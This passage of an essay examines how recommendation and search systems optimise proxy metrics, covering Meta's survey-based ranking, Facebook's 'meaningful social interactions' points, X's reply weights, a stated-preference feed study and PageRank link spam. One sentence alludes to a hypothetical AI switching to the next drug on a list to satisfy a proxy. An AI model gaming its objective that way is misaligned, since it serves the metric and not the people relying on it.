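Meta then compared the new ranking with the old one in a test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent. If these are relative changes, 20 low ratings in every 100 answers would fall to about 18.6. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and breaches of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34 percent.

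The ratings came from real users, so they show that the model's improvement wasn't confined to its own predictions. But neither the ratings nor engagement is a held-out measure, because the new ranking optimizes for answers to that survey and already uses likes, shares and viewing. Integrity violations are the closest thing to an independent check. They fell, but this was by far the smallest improvement.

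Another platform got similar results. *Unbiased Survey Modeling* (*USM*, 2024) describes a model trained on survey answers and designed to limit unpleasant experiences. After the platform launched it, reports fell by 1.75 percent, dislikes by 2.57 percent and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06 percent. The gains are modest, but they would be hard to explain if survey-trained ranking only moved the harm from one kind of complaint to another.

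A survey-trained model is a proxy for the survey, just as a chatbot's reward model is a proxy for its raters. Engineers sometimes forget that the survey is itself a proxy for the goal. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) sets out to maximize users' true satisfaction and assumes that questionnaire answers reflect it directly, which leaves only the problem of predicting the answers. If that assumption is wrong, better predictions will make the system better at optimizing for something other than true satisfaction.

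### Which question predicts a return visit

Much therefore depends on which question users are asked. In *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta study presented at the web and social media conference ICWSM in 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions. Between December 2024 and January 2025, users in 18 countries answered one of them just after a video appeared in their feed, even if they had skipped the video.

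The researchers first built a model to predict whether a user would return to watch videos the next day. It used 28 days of the user's history, same-day activity, reactions to the video and details such as age group. Then they added the answers to each question and checked whether the predictions improved.

| Question added to the model | Answers | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
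|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| How likely the user was to come back for similar posts (paraphrased) | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. For people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. The answers added information that weeks of behavioural data hadn't captured.

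Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers for every user and video, and used it to adjust a live ranking. If the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76 percent, the video got a fixed boost. If it was below 38 percent, the video lost points in proportion to the shortfall. Videos in between kept their original scores. The researchers set the lower threshold so that users would have no intention of returning for about 60 percent of the demoted videos, so the adjustment also penalizes quite a few that users like.

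They tested it for 14 days. Sessions per user, their measure of retention, rose by 0.030 percent, or three extra sessions in every 10,000. The margin of error was 0.026, so the true gain may be close to zero. Reported content fell by 1.36 percent, negative feedback by 1.5 percent and presses of the "not interested" button by 2.6 percent. (The paper also calls these changes percentage points, but that would make no sense for sessions per user.)

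The question was chosen to predict return visits, but it reduced complaints far more than it increased visits. Part of the reason may be that the model's inputs include signs of negative feedback, so it could learn to demote the kinds of video that people complain about. That makes the fall in complaints less independent evidence of improvement than it first appears, although it still benefits users.

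Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". They also measured reactions to single recommendations, not to a whole evening's viewing. Someone might want another video after each one and still regret the evening, the problem that led McFadden to surveys.

### What the choice of question shows about the goal

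People who blame the owner's aim read the study as evidence of what Meta wants. "Was this video worth your time?" is closer to what most users would call a good recommendation, but the answers did not help predict whether users would come back, and the researchers built their ranking on a question whose answers did. A video can be worth someone's time without bringing them back. A person who learns to fix a tap from one video may have no reason to open the app the next day. Meta's other announcements fit their reading. Meta judged the UTIS model a success partly because retention improved, and its *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* reported in October 2025 that US viewing time had risen by more than 20 percent in a year.

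The other reading is that Meta needed something to check its surveys against. People answer surveys carelessly or say what they think they should, and comparing their answers with their later behavior is a standard way to test whether a question measures anything real. Also, across types of content, people who gave high marks for "worth your time" tended to say they would return, with a correlation of 0.63. A ranking that raises one score would probably raise the other, at least at first. Meta hasn't discarded the alternatives, since the UTIS model uses the question about interests.

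The two readings differ on what an owner would do with a change that improves "worth your time" ratings but reduces visits. An owner who uses return visits only to check its surveys might keep the change, while an owner who wants the visits themselves would reject it. Bakhshi and colleagues could have helped distinguish these readings by asking users "Was this video worth your time?" during the 14-day test. The ranking wasn't optimized for that question, so the answers would have been a reasonable held-out measure. They reported visits, engagement and complaints instead. The results are good evidence that Meta can serve users and itself at the same time, but they don't show which it would choose if the two conflicted.

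### Judging the sequence by held-out measures

The record contradicts the strongest version of the relocation view, that every new metric moves an equal loss elsewhere. Misleading thumbnails became less rewarding, conspiracy videos became less common on a measure YouTube didn't control, and complaints on Facebook fell. If that view were right, some of these independent measures should have stayed flat or got worse.

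It is harder to show that successive metrics narrowed the gap, because that requires measuring the same thing across several metric changes, and each of these checks covers a different failure. Fewer conspiracy videos in 2020 doesn't mean that people regretted less of their viewing time than in 2012, and nobody has published a measure of regret that covers both years.

Another limitation of the controlled tests on Facebook is that creators had little reason to change what they made during them. People who make videos for a living earn money from the whole audience, and 10 million people are a small part of Facebook's. On YouTube, the worst exploits appeared after the site had used a metric for all its users long enough for people to build businesses on it. A test on only some users will usually end before that happens.

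YouTube could settle the question by asking a random sample of people, including some who have stopped visiting, the same question every year, such as whether they are glad of the time they spent on the site in the past month. It would have to keep the answers away from the teams that tune the ranking. The answers it already holds back come from the same survey that the ranking is tuned to satisfy, and Arab News reported in 2017 that the company released no satisfaction data on individual videos. The public evidence suggests that switching to watch time and demoting borderline videos reduced the problems that prompted those changes. It doesn't show whether the surveys or quality watch time did the same, or whether the problems that followed were getting smaller.

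## Social feeds: does the loss move to something unmeasured?

Years before Facebook began ranking Reels by survey answers, it made a much larger change to its main feed. Reporters later obtained the company's internal research on that change, which covers effects the new metric didn't measure.

### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the company's product teams a new goal. Instead of pointing users to relevant content, they were to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing on Facebook, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected users to spend less time on the site but to find that time "more valuable".

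Facebook also had a business reason, which it publicized less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. CNN's Metz dates the plan for a new metric to December 2017. One employee said in a training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," so the two reasons didn't obviously conflict.

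Facebook called the metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. An internal system assigned points to each response to a post, then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

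Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression. But the angry face counted as much as the heart. A staff member warned that the feed could end up with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

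MSI measured how much effort people put into responding, and people put a lot of effort into arguing. Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 300 likes and 10 significant comments, for 600 points. A post that starts an argument gets 20 likes, 60 angry faces and 40 significant comments, for 1,520 points. The argument scores more than twice as much with well under half as many responses.

### What happened to politics and news

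The change achieved part of what Zuckerberg had promised. People spent less time on Facebook, as he had predicted. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users considered them more meaningful. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day.

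Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many users felt their feeds had got worse. The ranking didn't optimize for the survey answers, so they are closer to a held-out measure than anything in the point system.

In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, they alone would have been worth 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed was struggling to reach anyone with its news videos and its articles about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that junk science and gross images were also doing well.

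Political parties had similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. The researchers heard much the same in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

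These witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and political parties that had turned nasty had a motive to blame the algorithm instead of themselves. Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but that period began during the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before Facebook made its change.

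Facebook's own data supported the complaints, however. Its researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and data scientists concluded that weighting reshared posts so heavily made angry voices louder. The Washington Post, quoted in Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, reported that the data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

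This is fairly strong evidence of relocation. Facebook reduced passive viewing, the problem it set out to solve, but hostility increased in a part of the feed where it counted as success under MSI. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the harm outweighed the benefits, although nobody has published a measure that compares the two on one scale.

Some of the loss also fell on people no user survey would reach. If Polish parties campaign more viciously because of Facebook's ranking, it affects even Poles who have never had an account. YouTube's and Meta's surveys ask viewers about videos they have just watched, so even well-worded questions can't detect that kind of harm.

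### Which repairs Facebook accepted

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who wrote them. The team later focused on a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI. When deciding whether to show someone a post, Facebook also used it to predict how many comments and reshares the post would get from other people if that person passed it on. A post could rank highly in a person's feed because Facebook predicted it would start an argument among strangers.

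Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information helped slow the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The reported findings don't include the size of the effect, so we can't compare it with the earlier harm.

The team then asked to extend the change to other topics. According to an April 2020 internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the work, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to improve people's well-being, even though it expected engagement to fall somewhat. Two years later, it was judging a repair to MSI partly by whether the repair would lower MSI. This made the metric's worst flaws the hardest to fix, because if a post's score comes mostly from arguments, removing the arguments greatly lowers the score.

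In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president for News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. User surveys had prompted a broader effort to show less politics, and Facebook had also faced criticism over the attack on the US Capitol that January.

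The tests on Reels did not show what Meta would do if serving users reduced engagement. This episode partly does. Meta accepted lower engagement for civic and health information, refused to for most other topics, and reconsidered that refusal more than a year later under public pressure. The refusal is evidence for people who blame the owner's aim. But Zuckerberg would have made the same decision if he believed, as he may have, that MSI measured something users valued. In that case, he was protecting a bad proxy rather than knowingly putting the company first.

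Facebook disputed that its ranking had divided people. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Backstrom said that people will find ways to exploit "any optimization", and that Facebook employed a team to find and limit those exploits. According to Canal Meio, another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had tested several versions of the ranking and done significant research before launching it.

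The earlier tests, like the later ones on Reels, couldn't show how publishers and political parties would write once the ranking applied to everyone, and those groups were the ones who turned to outrage.

### X's reward for replies

X, formerly Twitter, has also rewarded replies heavily. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*.

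X published newer weights in August 2026, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains how they work. For each post, a model estimates the probability that a particular user will take each of about sixty actions, such as liking, replying or reporting. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. These weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts, so one report doesn't cancel 468 likes, though some users believed it did. Rare actions also need larger weights to have any effect, so the weights don't necessarily mean that X values a reply ten times as much as a like. But the formula gives a grateful reply and an angry one the same weight.

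Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined what this does to people's feeds. They asked 715 American users about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and humility, and collected each user's two feeds in September and October 2024. The Following feed contains posts from accounts the user has chosen, and the For You feed contains posts that X's algorithm selects.

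On X, posts from followed accounts tended to match users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the mismatch came mainly from replies. Replies made up 6.8 percent of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The mismatch affected Democrats more than Republicans, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. The researchers observed feeds without changing them, so they can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

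X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since confirmed much of that explanation. In August 2026, Bier wrote that the model's predictions of replies had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry. X had known that angry replies led people to see more such posts, so in July it increased the reward for predicted replies to friends' posts. Bier said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow* (Moon, 2026) covered the change when X introduced it.

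Bier described the increase as "15x", but the published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, so the new weight of 20 is four times the old one. The increase applies to original posts by the user's mutual followers. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. The table shows how these settings would affect three invented posts if only likes and replies counted.

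| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger insults the user's party | 6% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Friend shares a holiday photo | 3% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Friend insults the user's party | 6% | 2% | 0.31 | 1.21 |

The bonus moves the photo from below the stranger's insult to well above it, which could explain why ragebait fell. It takes into account whether the user knows the author, which the old weights ignored, and most people would probably rather talk to friends than argue with strangers. But the friend's insult gains the most and still comes first. If many of a user's friends post about politics, X may have changed only who makes the user angry.

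Bier didn't say how X identifies ragebait or whether it counts posts from friends. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), released in June, compared the For You and Following feeds before the bonus existed. For You contained 80.3 percent more toxic content for left-leaning users, but the difference for right-leaning users was not significant. Outsiders could repeat that audit now to get a held-out measure of the change.

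X has separately tried to stop people from soliciting replies. It shares revenue with popular accounts, and some formed "reply rings", whose members replied to one another to earn more. X stopped counting replies toward those payments, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026). *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July X began using Grok, its AI system, to remove accounts from the revenue programme if they solicit engagement.

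By late November, X also appeared to be preparing to apply the same idea to ranking. Its published code seems to include labels for posts that push people to reply, and a labelled post would get no points for predicted replies. The code doesn't show whether the rule is in force.

Such a label should work against posts that ask for replies, such as "Agree or disagree?" But people also reply to insults, which don't ask for replies. If X labels only explicit requests, accounts that want replies will have a reason to provoke people instead, much as Yudkowsky's AI turned to the next drug on the list. It's too early to know whether accounts have made this switch.

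### Ranking the same tweets by what people say they want

A platform could rank posts by stated preference instead of engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to a controlled test of that change. The study compared three ways of ranking tweets for the same people at the same moment, whereas on a live platform the available posts and their readers change along with the ranking.

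The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For each political tweet, they also said which side it favoured, whether it expressed hostility toward an opposing group, and how it made them feel about each side.

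The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward an opposing group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
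| Reader wants similar tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants similar tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68 percent of tweets in the chronological feed. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in place of the participants.

The chronological feed shows how much anger people would see just from the accounts they follow, so the extra anger in the engagement feed came from the ranking. People told the researchers they liked the engagement feed slightly more overall but its political tweets less, though they may secretly want the angriest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so it did well on its proxy but, for political tweets, poorly on what people said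 they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then simulated the swap. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had rated as 1 if the person wanted to see similar tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. They then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The feed was certain to do well on stated preference because they had used it to select the tweets. They hadn't selected for anger or hostility, so those ratings can serve as held-out measures.

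Compared with the engagement feed, the new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisanship and less hostility toward opposing groups, although nobody had optimized for these improvements.

Hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share of political tweets as before. Likewise, the feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Readers had removed the hostility that bothered them and kept the rest. Their feelings about either side also didn't differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed.

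The new feed only partly relocated the loss. It narrowed the gap without moving the loss elsewhere if the goal is for people to enjoy their feeds. But if the goal includes political opponents understanding each other, the new feed kept much of the old loss and added another, since readers now saw less of what the other side had to say. A survey that asks people only what they want to see would not reveal this, because they are content with the result. YouTube ratings have the same problem when viewers give five stars to a hoax.

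Stated preferences don't always narrow what people see. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts by members of their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own race without thinking and regret it when asked, but favour their own party on purpose.

### How much twenty tweets can show

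Choosing ten tweets out of twenty applies very little optimization pressure. A platform chooses from thousands, and its results could differ in either direction. Readers might welcome polite tweets from the other side if more were available. The experiment had few because Twitter's engagement algorithm had chosen half of the pool. But a platform could also find ten tweets that flatter the reader's side perfectly.

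The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. More importantly, no one wrote tweets with the simulated feed in mind. If a platform adopted it, politicians and publishers would learn what their supporters say they want, and attacks on the other side would remain a safe choice.

Milli and colleagues also tested a version of the feed that breaks ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward an opposing group. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores. Suppose a reader wants more tweets like seven of the twenty, is indifferent to eight and rejects five. The feed needs three of the eight, which the reader rated equally, so it chooses those without such hostility first.

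This version greatly reduced the amplification of hostile tweets compared with both the engagement and chronological feeds, without showing people more tweets from their own side. By construction, it satisfied readers' stated preferences exactly as well as the version that broke ties at random. The improvement came from adding a measure of something the ratings had left out, and no one had to give up a tweet they had asked for.

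A platform might find this harder to copy. With thousands of tweets to choose from, it could fill a feed entirely with ones the reader wants. It could then make the feed less hostile only by choosing among tweets the reader wants equally or by overriding some preferences. It would also need an automatic measure of hostility, which people would try to evade, perhaps through sarcasm or code words. Someone would have to decide how to distinguish hostility from legitimate criticism.

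Another option is to ask people about their values instead of about individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 141 and 250 people, re-ranking feeds to match values users had chosen. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a browser extension that does this. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of X users' values, warned that such feeds could become echo chambers, which is essentially what happened to political tweets in the simulation. Epstein suspects that many people value hearing from those who disagree with them, but has no data on this. If they do, a feed could take that value into account too.

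### When researchers change real feeds

Field experiments can show how a different ranking affects people over weeks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week randomized trial on X in 2023, comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological one. They ran two experiments at once, turning the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

The researchers concluded that the algorithm shapes political attitudes and that the effects last after it is turned off. Turning it off had little effect on people's political views or on whom they followed, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). The algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and activists and demoted traditional news outlets.

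The effect probably lasts partly because algorithms influence whom people follow. Milli and colleagues point out that users are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so a chronological feed gradually fills with accounts that the algorithm introduced. Removing the algorithm leaves those accounts in place. If a platform replaces its metric and finds no improvement, the reason may therefore be lasting damage from the old metric. Similarly, a user who switches to a chronological feed, as Australia's new law will allow, still follows accounts that the algorithm helped to choose.

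Field experiments also leave everyone else posting to suit the usual ranking, as the Reels tests did. In a study published in 2023, Guess and colleagues reported that changes to Facebook's and Instagram's ranking, tested for up to three months, had no significant effect on how hostile users felt toward the other political side. But if the Polish party was right about why its posts became more negative, much of the harm from Facebook's 2018 change came through what people chose to write, and re-ranking a few thousand feeds would do little to reduce it. A better test would change the ranking for a whole country or language, leave it in place long enough for parties and publishers to adapt, and compare what they post with what similar accounts post elsewhere.

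## Search ranking: do exploits return after each update?

Google changes its search ranking for everyone at once, and website owners have had more than 25 years to adapt. A high position brings visitors and money, so an industry called search engine optimization (SEO) helps sites rank higher. Some of its work makes pages more useful or easier to find. Google calls the rest webspam, tricks that lift pages higher than they deserve. Search is therefore a long-running case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial failure.

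### Links as votes

Google's original proxy for a page's importance was PageRank. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) describes it as a mechanical measure of the interest and attention people give a page. Each link counts as a vote, and votes from high-scoring pages count for more. In the usual version, a page passes on 85 percent of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. The remaining 15 percent of the total score is split equally among all pages.

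Suppose the web has only three pages, whose scores add up to 1. Each page gets a base score of 0.05. The library page's score is that 0.05 plus 85 percent of the museum page's 0.40.

| Page | Links to | Score | Score after the shop builds a link farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Shop and museum | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Shop | Museum | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Museum | Library | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Three empty pages | Shop | | 0.15 each |

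The shop starts in last place. Its owner then creates three empty pages that link only to the shop, and replaces the shop's link to the museum with links to those pages. The shop now ranks first, and even the empty pages outrank the library.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that this arrangement gives the favoured page the highest score possible with a given number of extra pages. By their formula, 100 empty pages give it about 310 times the score of a page that nobody links to. Two owners with farms of that size can each raise their main page's score by another 85 percent if they link their main pages to each other and drop the links back to the empty ones. Some owners cooperate for mutual benefit, and others pay for the service.

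*Topical TrustRank* describes a proposed repair called TrustRank, in which experts choose a set of trustworthy sites and only those sites receive a starting score. If the library were the only trusted site in the example, the empty pages would have no starting score to pass on. But the shop would still come first, with 0.36, because the library links to it and the farm keeps that score circulating. Under TrustRank, spammers would need a link from a trusted site, which they might buy or post on an unmoderated bulletin board.

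### From subdomains to content farms

One early exploit came back within months. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, recalls in *Google 2000 vs. Google 2011* that search engines often used to return 50 results from the same site. In February 2000, Google began showing at most two from each hostname, the part of a web address that identifies a site. Spammers soon divided their sites into subdomains, each with its own hostname, and by October one site held seven of the top ten places for "buy domain name". Google later wrote stronger code to stop this.

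*Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, reported that spam had increased dramatically by the mid-2000s and was degrading search results. In January 2011, Google reported that its results contained less than half as much spam as five years earlier, although AFP's *Google targets spam-laden websites* (2011) noted a "slight uptick" in recent months. Google's announcement, reposted as *Google search and search engine spam* (2011), explained that the company had been indexing more pages, faster, and had picked up some spam along with the good content.

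By then, complaints had shifted to content farms such as eHow, which produced articles to match popular searches, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011). Their articles were on topic, so a filter for fake links or repeated keywords could miss them. In February 2011, Google released an update, later known as Panda, to demote sites that copied others or offered little of value. It noticeably changed the results of 11.8 percent of searches.

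Google had something close to a held-out measure of whether Panda worked. A week before the update, it had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that Panda didn't use this data, yet affected 84 percent of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This is good evidence that Panda demoted sites users disliked, but it doesn't show how many good sites Panda also demoted. By April, Google (2011) had begun to use data on blocked sites in the ranking itself, so the data could no longer serve as an independent check.

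In April 2012, another update, Penguin, targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) estimated that users might notice changes in 3.1 percent of English searches and 5 percent of Polish ones, where spam was heavier. On one affected site, software had reworded the text until it made no sense, and the links in it led to unrelated pages. Google wouldn't say which signals it used, for fear of helping spammers.

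Link spam remained popular. Google (2020) reported that its systems caught more than 90 percent of it in 2019. Google then trained SpamBrain, its machine-learning spam detector, to recognize sites that build spammy links and sites that exist to pass them on. Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain found 50 times more link-spam sites than the previous link update had. Either link spam had grown a lot or the 90 percent figure left out spam that Google couldn't yet recognize.

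### What clicks and raters add

Site owners write their own text and can arrange their own links, so Google also relies on evidence that they control less directly. The US antitrust case against Google revealed how much it uses clicks. Google's Navboost system records which results people choose after each search. Google also records how long people hover over a result and how quickly they return to the results page, which can expose a page that attracts clicks but disappoints visitors. According to court documents quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Navboost trains on 13 months of this data, which would take Bing more than 17 years to collect.

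Google learns little from clicks on searches that few people make. It developed language models partly to make up for this, by generalizing from searches where it has plenty of data. Spammers have an incentive to target these rare searches, where a page faces less competition and leaves less of a record.

Google also pays human raters to judge its results, as Chen's proposal for Facebook noted. Spammers can't easily reach the raters, but they can write pages that raters will consider relevant. An article called "The 10 best headphones" is highly relevant to someone shopping for headphones, even if its writer has never tried any of them.

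### A year of product searches

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked this kind of article for a year. They searched for the "best" product in 7,392 categories and saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. After a first round in August 2022, they repeated the searches about every two weeks from late October until September 19, 2023. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking in that time. Three were "helpful content" updates, aimed at pages written to rank well instead of to help readers, and three concerned product reviews.

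The researchers' main sign of commercial motive was the affiliate link, which earns a website a commission when a reader clicks it and buys something. They also ran the searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by simple word matching. Two of the researchers sorted the sites that appeared most often into categories.

| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
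| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Frequent sites that were spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Frequent sites that were review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Frequent sites with authentic reviews | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

On the commercial search engines, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, and their text was simpler and more repetitive. In a large collection of web pages, only 2.35 percent had affiliate links. The more basic search engine may have returned less spam because nobody writes pages to rank well on it, but it also returned fewer reviews of any kind, which could explain part of the difference.

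Pure spam sites usually disappeared quickly, often within two weeks of a Google update. Review farms lasted longer, and updates often removed them only temporarily. To follow the most commercial pages, Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the number of affiliate links that only 5 percent of pages exceeded. On Google, this number fell sharply after September 2022 and fell again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered.

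Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect of Google's updates "noticeable, yet mostly short-lived". They don't estimate how long it lasted, but the three product-review updates were about 22 weeks and 7 weeks apart, so pages regained some of their lost ranking within weeks or months.

Affiliate spam on Google was somewhat lower at the end of the year than at the start. But the variety of words on each page declined on all the search engines, so the writing may have got worse. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites. Many were respected publications that had added a low-quality review section, which let them profit from product searches without looking like spam sites.

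The largest improvement was on Bing, where the same measure of affiliate links fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. Bing may have cracked down on spam, or some spam sites may have shut down after Google demoted them. In the second case, Google's updates would have reduced the total amount of spam instead of moving it to another search engine.

404 Media's headline about the study, *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*, was typical. Search Engine Roundtable's Barry Schwartz and Google both objected that the study found Google had improved. Google added that the study covered only product reviews and found Google ahead of its competitors. These points are fair, but the timing of the study favours Google. The first round of searches came shortly before one helpful content update, and the last came five days after another. Spam should be near its peak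 just before an update and near its low point soon after, so comparing the two rounds may exaggerate the improvement.

The measures are also rough, partly because honest reviewers use affiliate links too. The two researchers who sorted the sites agreed on 76 percent of them and often disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm. They didn't ask searchers whether the results had helped them choose a product.

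### Borrowed reputations

In March 2024, Google introduced policies against three practices, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The first two were publishing huge numbers of pages to manipulate rankings and buying expired web addresses for the reputation they had built up. The third, which Google calls site reputation abuse and others call "parasite SEO", is publishing outside content on a respected site so that it ranks on that site's reputation. This resembles getting a link from the library in the three-page example, except that the spammer's content appears on the respected site itself.

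Some publishers changed their practices. Forbes removed its coupon directory days before Google began enforcing the reputation policy in May 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable, and dropped freelancers because of the policy that December. The European Commission later opened an investigation into the policy. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google called the investigation misguided and noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. Google may therefore have to defend a new ranking rule in court as well as protect it from spammers.

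Other spammers exploit a site's reputation without its consent. Hacked websites were a major source of spam in 2010, and Google reported a 70 percent reduction in them in 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 2021 Web Spam Report* (2022). In *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024), Wu, Xue and colleagues studied a technique that exploits high-ranking sites without having to keep them hacked. Spammers had used it on tens of thousands of sites, and their advertisements appeared on all four search engines in the study. We don't know whether they adopted it because hacking had become harder, but it gave them a way around Google's progress against hacking.

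### AI-written pages and AI answers

Google allows AI-written pages but treats them as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings. That rule is hard to enforce because a useful page and a manipulative one can look similar. Confino (2024), in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*, reported on complaints that AI was adding to search spam.

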